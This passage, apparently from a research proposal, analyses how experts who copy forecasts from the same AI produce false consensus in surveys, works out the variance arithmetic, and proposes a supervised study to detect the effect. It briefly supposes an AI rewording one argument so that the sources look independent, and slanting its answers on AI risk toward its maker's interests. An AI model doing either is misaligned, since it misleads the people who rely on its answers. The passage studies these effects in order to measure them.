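The model assumes that people reason perfectly and know how widely others use the AI. Real people often fail to notice that several opinions share one source, so they may give repeated AI answers too much weight.

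AI can also create agreement in a survey where nobody sees anyone else's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 experts copy their forecast from the same AI and the other 40 work alone. If the AI and each independent expert have the same error variance, σ², and all their errors are unrelated, the average of the 100 answers has an error variance of:

(0.6² + 0.4² ÷ 40) × σ² = 0.364σ²

The effective number of independent judgments is 1 ÷ 0.364, or about 2.7. The investigator would see 60 matching answers, and anonymity wouldn't change them, because the respondents aren't afraid of anyone. If the respondents also asked the AI to write their reasons, it could phrase the same argument in 60 different ways and make the sources look separate. On AI risk, the shared error might favor a company's interests, since AI companies influence how their models answer questions about it.

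The study can measure this by having participants give their first forecasts in a supervised session without AI, then letting a random half revise them with its help. If the assisted forecasts are closer together than the unassisted ones, the AI is creating agreement. The investigators should also ask the leading models the same questions and compare their answers with what participants wrote. Comparing users of different chatbots is less reliable, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.
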